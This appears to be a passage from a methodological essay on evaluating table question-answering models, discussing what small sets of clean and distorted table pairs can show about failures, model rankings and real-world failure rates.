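A small set can most easily show that a failure exists. One pair is enough if people can repair the distorted table, the answer key is correct, and the model repeatedly solves the clean version and fails the distorted one. The 11 distorted items that GPT-5.2 failed are stronger evidence, since they are too many to blame on chance.

Fifty pairs can also show roughly how large a failure is on faults like those in the set. For the three models that were run on both Microsoft tests, the drops on the small set were within six points of those on the large one. On both sets, TableGPT2 lost most of its correct answers when the tables were distorted, while DeepSeek kept most of its own. Claims about an intervention's effect need more care because the effect may be much smaller than the drop, as it was with the warning.

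A small set can reliably rank models only where the gaps between them are wide. DeepSeek led TableGPT2 by 48 points on the small set's distorted tables and by 44 points in the large set. TableGPT2 led TableLLM by one question in the small set and by about three points in the large set, which may still not be enough to separate them. Before publishing even a wide gap, the benchmark's makers need to audit the answer keys and make sure that neither the ranked models nor closely related ones helped choose the items.

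Neither Microsoft set can show how often a model fails in actual use, and adding more items of the same kind wouldn't help. *RADAR* warns against treating a benchmark score as proof of real-world readiness, and recommends combining it with real-world testing and human evaluation. An office that wants a failure rate has to sample its own work. It could draw 300 table questions at random from the past year, whether or not the tables are damaged, have staff establish the right answers, and run the model on the tables as they are. If the model failed nine of them, the estimated failure rate would be 3%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.6%. The sample might include few tables with a vertical shift, so the office would still need the expert-made pairs to find out how the model handles one.
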